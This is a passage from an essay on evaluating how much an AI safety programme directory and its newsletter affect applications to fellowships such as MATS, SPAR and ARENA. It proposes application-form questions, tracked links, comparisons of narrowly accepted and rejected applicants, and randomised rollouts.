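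She also describes jobs, especially senior operations roles, that attract hundreds of applicants but almost no suitable ones. In the interview study, nine candidates didn't know which parts of their experience employers cared about. Better information could help people like these even though there are many applicants.

The objection seems right about junior technical researchers but much weaker for experienced managers and for programmes with empty places. A page that sends another thousand computer science students to MATS will mostly disappoint them. The same page could help the field by sending some of them to a fellowship with unfilled places. To do that, it would need to show the number of applications and places in the last round. These figures would need regular updates because a label like SPAR's becomes less accurate as people respond to it, as SPAR warns.

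Rejection emails are another place to do this. Żurek suggests that programmes include a short list of similar ones that are open or about to open, and a link to AISafety.com's training page would save them from compiling it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* goes further by sorting programmes into stages of readiness, with MATS in the most competitive stage and SPAR and ARENA in the one before it. The author admits that the placements are partly guesswork, but a rejected applicant could still use them to choose a more realistic programme.

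### Cheap tests

The easiest method would be to add questions to application forms. Programmes could ask "Where did you first hear of this programme?", with "AISafety.com or another directory" as one of the answers, and then "What else did you use before applying?" The second question would identify applicants who first got a link from a friend but also used a directory. A third could ask how likely they were to have heard of the programme before the deadline without that source. Their answers would be guesses, but they would narrow a range that currently runs from almost nobody to half.

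Programmes should publish the answers separately for all applicants and for accepted applicants. This would directly test the objection about queues. If 10% of all applicants came from a directory but only 2% of accepted applicants did, the directory would mostly be adding applicants who get rejected. If the two shares were about equal, applicants from the directory would be about as suitable as the rest.

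Tracked links can supply some of this without asking anyone. A programme adds a tag to the address of its application page, and its software records which tag each visitor arrived with. MATS already does this. Dhan (2026) advertised MATS's autumn round on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, using an application link that included the list's name. AISafety.com could tag all its outgoing links in the same way, and programmes could save the tag with each application. This would undercount applicants who came from the site, because some people see a listing and later return to the programme through a search engine. It also wouldn't show who would have applied anyway.

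Answering that last question requires a comparison. For training programmes, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, using public sources to check who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The programmes already have applicants' scores, though they would need consent or another legal basis to reuse them. The groups are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

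A website can't copy this design because it doesn't reject anyone. It could release a new page first in some regions, chosen at random, and compare applications from those regions with applications from the rest. The main difficulty is again the small number of applications. Suppose a programme gets 571 applications, as ARENA did, and half would normally come from each group of regions. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 48 applications between the groups, so the page would have to raise applications by about 17% for anyone to be fairly sure it had worked. With ten programmes of that size, a rise of about 5% would be enough. People also share links across borders, which would make the page's effect look smaller than it is.

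The weekly newsletter would be easier to test, since the team can choose who receives what. It could send a listing to a random half of subscribers one week and to the other half the next, with a different tagged link for each. Comparing the two halves' applications after the first week would show how many people apply because of the newsletter and how many find the programme without it, if the application form also asks for an email address to match against the list. The team should get subscribers' permission first and use only programmes with distant deadlines, so that the second half still has time to apply.
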